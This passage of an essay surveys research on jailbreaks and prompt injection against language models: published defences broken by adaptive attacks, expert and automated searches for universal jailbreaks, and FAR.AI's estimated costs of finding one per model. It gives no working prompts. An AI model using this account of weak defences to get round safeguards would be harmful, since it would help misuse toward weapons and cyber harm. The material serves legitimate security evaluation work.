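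Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who again include Tramèr and Debenedetti, consider some such trade-off unavoidable. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They propose building narrower agents instead. A customer service agent that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, and never reads the results, is immune to instructions hidden in those results, but it can do much less than a general-purpose agent.

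None of this helps against jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whom CaMeL trusts, and the harm is in the text the model writes rather than in an action that other software could block.

### The case for facing real attackers

*Position* itself sets out several opposing views, including the most direct objection to the advice. On this view, the problems may look harder only because researchers have stopped studying toy problems. They could have invented an equivalent of the 8/255 limit for text, such as allowing jailbreaks to change only a few words of a sentence. They mostly chose to study attackers who can write whatever they like, because real attackers can. The missing definitions would then be a sign that the field is finally working on the right problem.

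Image research gives the objection some support. *Ares* (2022) said that practitioners found the usual threat model unmotivating, and cited a survey in which organisations that knew about adversarial examples still thought the subject "looks futuristic". In a section of arguments against their own position, Schwinn and colleagues point out that a defence that does well against small pixel changes may fail when someone alters the colours, when the weather changes or when an attacker puts a printed patch in the scene. Certificates have the same problem, because a proof that no change of up to 8 steps alters the answer doesn't cover a change of 30 steps, which an attacker with a printed patch can easily make.

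Schwinn and colleagues add that people, rather than attack programs, found some of the simplest jailbreaks for leading models. Researchers working only on a well-defined sub-problem would probably have missed them. Many threats to new products will have no formal definition when they first appear, and someone has to look for them.

Rando and his co-authors do not directly answer the "right problem" view where they describe it, but they in effect answer it by dividing papers into two kinds. They do not object to attacks on real products that aim to show something is wrong, but they do object to papers that leave the problem as vague as it is in the real world and still present their results as scientific measurements. Schwinn and colleagues likewise present narrow problems as a complement to realistic testing, so that not every paper has to address the complete picture.

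That answers the objection as far as the division of labour goes, but researchers still need a way to choose a narrow problem. Progress on the pixel limit brought little protection against attackers who ignored it. CaMeL is a better example to follow because its designers kept the realistic attacker and narrowed the property they wanted to guarantee, so what they proved applies to agents people might use. Neither position paper offers a similar property for jailbreaks, and it's unclear whether anyone can find one.

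Schwinn and colleagues also consider the objection that AI develops so fast that the results of careful work on small problems will be obsolete before anyone can use them. This is a real danger for measurements on a particular model. It is less of a danger for CaMeL, because its guarantee doesn't depend on which model writes the program, and the drop in completed tasks from using it has tended to be smaller with more capable models.

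## Are language models becoming more secure?

Dangerous knowledge can take many forms, which complicates the hope that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on images. Some researchers have tried to get around this by looking for patterns in a model's internal signals that appear whenever it is about to write something harmful, whatever the wording. In *Position*, Rando and his co-authors doubt that this approach will keep working, because newer attacks got past similar detectors for adversarial images.

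Other optimists think a company may be able to make successful attacks rare enough by surrounding its model with filters and monitors and keeping how these defenses work secret. Rando et al. agree that such systems protect users, but object that outsiders can't test them properly. They cite earlier cases in which keeping researchers out led to serious security breaches.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr accept that newer models resist typical attacks better than older ones, but they do not accept that this holds in the worst case.

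A model can become more secure on average without becoming more secure in the worst case. Suppose testers try 10,000 known attacks on an old model and a new one, and 2,000 work on the old model but only 2 work on the new one. On average the new model is a thousand times better, and most people who try to misuse it will give up. But if one of those 2 attacks is a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any harmful request, an attacker who finds it can get as much out of the new model as out of the old.

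### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the new paper's attack succeeded 96% of the time.

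| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | Above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |

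Circuit Breakers is one of the defences that work on a model's internal signals, so its failure supports the authors' doubts about that approach.

The developers of these defences had mostly tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with a standard attack program and little computing time. By 2020, nearly all developers of image defences had at least tried an adaptive attack, though the thirteen defences re-tested that year still failed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing is now worse than it was in image research a decade ago.

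Two of the group's main authors also wrote *Position*, so these results aren't independent support for it. The group did check every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't just exploited a flaw in the scoring. A more important limit is that they used plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They also followed each paper's own test where they could, so the percentages aren't suitable for ranking the defences. Apart from Google's Model Armor, these were mostly research defences, and the group attacked them one at a time. The results are strong evidence about the quality of published tests, but weaker evidence about the layered systems that large companies run.

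The group also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. This fits the claim in *Position* that people find stronger attacks than programs do, though it compares the combined results of hundreds of people with those of one program. The claim has not held as a general rule since February 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

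### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute has tested company systems since 2023, and it records how long its experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using an already public weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

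That is a fortyfold increase, but it compares only one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. The Institute found much less progress for some other systems, most other kinds of misuse, and models with public weights. It had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and these attacks got answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. By the worst-case standard, then, nothing had changed in two years, although the best systems had become much harder to attack.

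More capable models were not automatically harder to attack. In a public attack contest, the models' scores on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attacks. The Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into building and testing defences. If so, newer models are harder to attack only when their developers have made that effort.

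Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are one product of such work. They are separate models that read a conversation and block harmful exchanges, and they were trained on artificial examples based on a set of written rules. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe improved versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and test them against an explicit criterion of success.

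Their testers look for a single strategy that gets answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model draws up a checklist of what a harmful answer would contain. An answer counts if it meets at least half as many checklist items as an unprotected model's answer. A strategy that succeeds on more than five questions is a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that succeeds on all eight is a universal jailbreak. This is close to the kind of problem Rando and his co-authors recommend, with one narrow type of harm and a numerical threshold, although a language model still grades the answers.

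Testers made 695,000 attempts against an older version and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of them universal. They then made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours against the version Anthropic built for everyday use and found one, which was not universal. The new version also takes little compute to run and rarely interferes with use. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the system in the 2025 paper.

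So few attacks succeeded that luck could matter. At the older version's rate, testers would expect to find three or four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time. The results for an intermediate version are another reason for caution, because the paid testers found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

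The first stage of the everyday version is a simple formula that monitors the model's internal signals as it writes and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, Cunningham and colleagues found that the formula and a classifier together caught more attacks than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Circuit Breakers failed completely when it was the only defence, so internal signals may be more useful when combined with other defences.

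### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has tried to express security as a price. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area. Each price is an estimate of what someone with FAR.AI's software would spend to find one universal attack by random search.

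| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The announcement also overstates the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 by describing it as working in every area. The technical report counts attacks that work in at least one area, and none of the expert's attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

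This is the best evidence against the claim that the field has made no progress, because the same attacks had completely different results on models from the same months. Earlier studies mostly compared a company's new model with its old one. If anything, the conditions favoured the weaker models, because Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning setting throughout, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, while Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium setting in the first round.

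The leaderboard doesn't show that newer models are always safer. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI's judge was a set of three automated checks, and its errors mostly made models look safer. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, it counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the 75% threshold. The same judge counted 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so these errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the models, but they do make a count of zero less certain.

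### What it means to hold

Even with a perfect judge, 1,000 failures would not rule out many working attacks among the 100 million possible ones. If 0.3% of those attacks, or 300,000, were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues recognise this, and give the $14,000 as a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak if one exists.

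They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) suggests that this omission matters most for the strongest models. The study tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models blocked nearly all attempts to disguise a request in a fixed way, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted.

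The result depends heavily on the tester. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that held up, but OpenAI reports in its system card that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. These attacks worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each attack before launch, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

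OpenAI let the Institute's testers read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and told them immediately when a classifier had flagged something. FAR.AI didn't have this help, and neither do ordinary attackers. Some of the model's apparent security may therefore come from secrecy, though the Institute's testers also had different skills and methods, and FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had made its repairs.

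Rando and his co-authors object to secrecy because it gets in the way of rigorous, repeatable testing. But a company can still let outsiders examine a system it keeps secret from the public. The Institute tested this one thoroughly and published an uncomfortable result through OpenAI itself. Other teams can't repeat the test, though, because they can't get the same access without OpenAI's permission and can't attack the version that existed before the repairs.

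Companies and attackers also disagree about what counts as a break. Soon after Fable 5 came out, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and Anthropic said it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. A shared scale would help, but the ratings would be more credible if they came from an organisation without a model of its own.

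Part of Fable 5's protection in cybersecurity comes from making it less useful. When its classifiers detect a cyber request, they pass it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Attackers who fail to get past the classifiers get less help, and so do legitimate users whose requests the classifiers flag.

### Whether a higher cost counts as progress

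Nasr and his co-authors accept that some defences are secure only because breaking them takes too many resources. Modern cryptography works this way, since breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has. But they wouldn't call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. By that standard, a defence that can be broken with seven hours of an expert's time or $14,000 is far from secure.

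The UK AI Security Institute uses a more practical standard. It expects safeguards on the most capable models to delay misuse, giving governments and companies time to prepare. It also thinks a novice would have needed far longer than its expert's seven hours. That delay may be enough to prevent an attempt by someone who wants help with a weapon and has no experience of attacking models, but it would hardly hinder a government with its own hackers.

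One person can also find a universal jailbreak and share it, and others can then use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. Making jailbreaks hard to find therefore protects a model only if the developer also blocks them quickly. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of cyber tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further protections. This shows that OpenAI can stop an attack it knows about, which has always been the easier part of defending a model.

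Attackers used to face another disadvantage, because jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on Claude Opus 4 lowered its score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Jailbreaks no longer seem to reduce performance reliably. With its safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks under OpenAI's best jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

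Some specialists have nonetheless become less pessimistic about defence. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade, was until recently pessimistic about stopping people who want to use AI to do as much harm as possible, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard. His change of view seems justified for the best-defended systems. Attacks that once took minutes now take hours or more, largely because of the layered, partly secret safeguards that Rando and his colleagues were suspicious of.

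But an attacker can choose which model to use. If Fable 5 refuses, they can try Grok 4.5, where finding a jailbreak cost $58, if it is capable enough for the task. Models with public weights limit the gain in security further, because anyone can cheaply remove their trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would keep a dangerous ability out of reach for less than a year, unless developers of open models find a way to leave that ability out.
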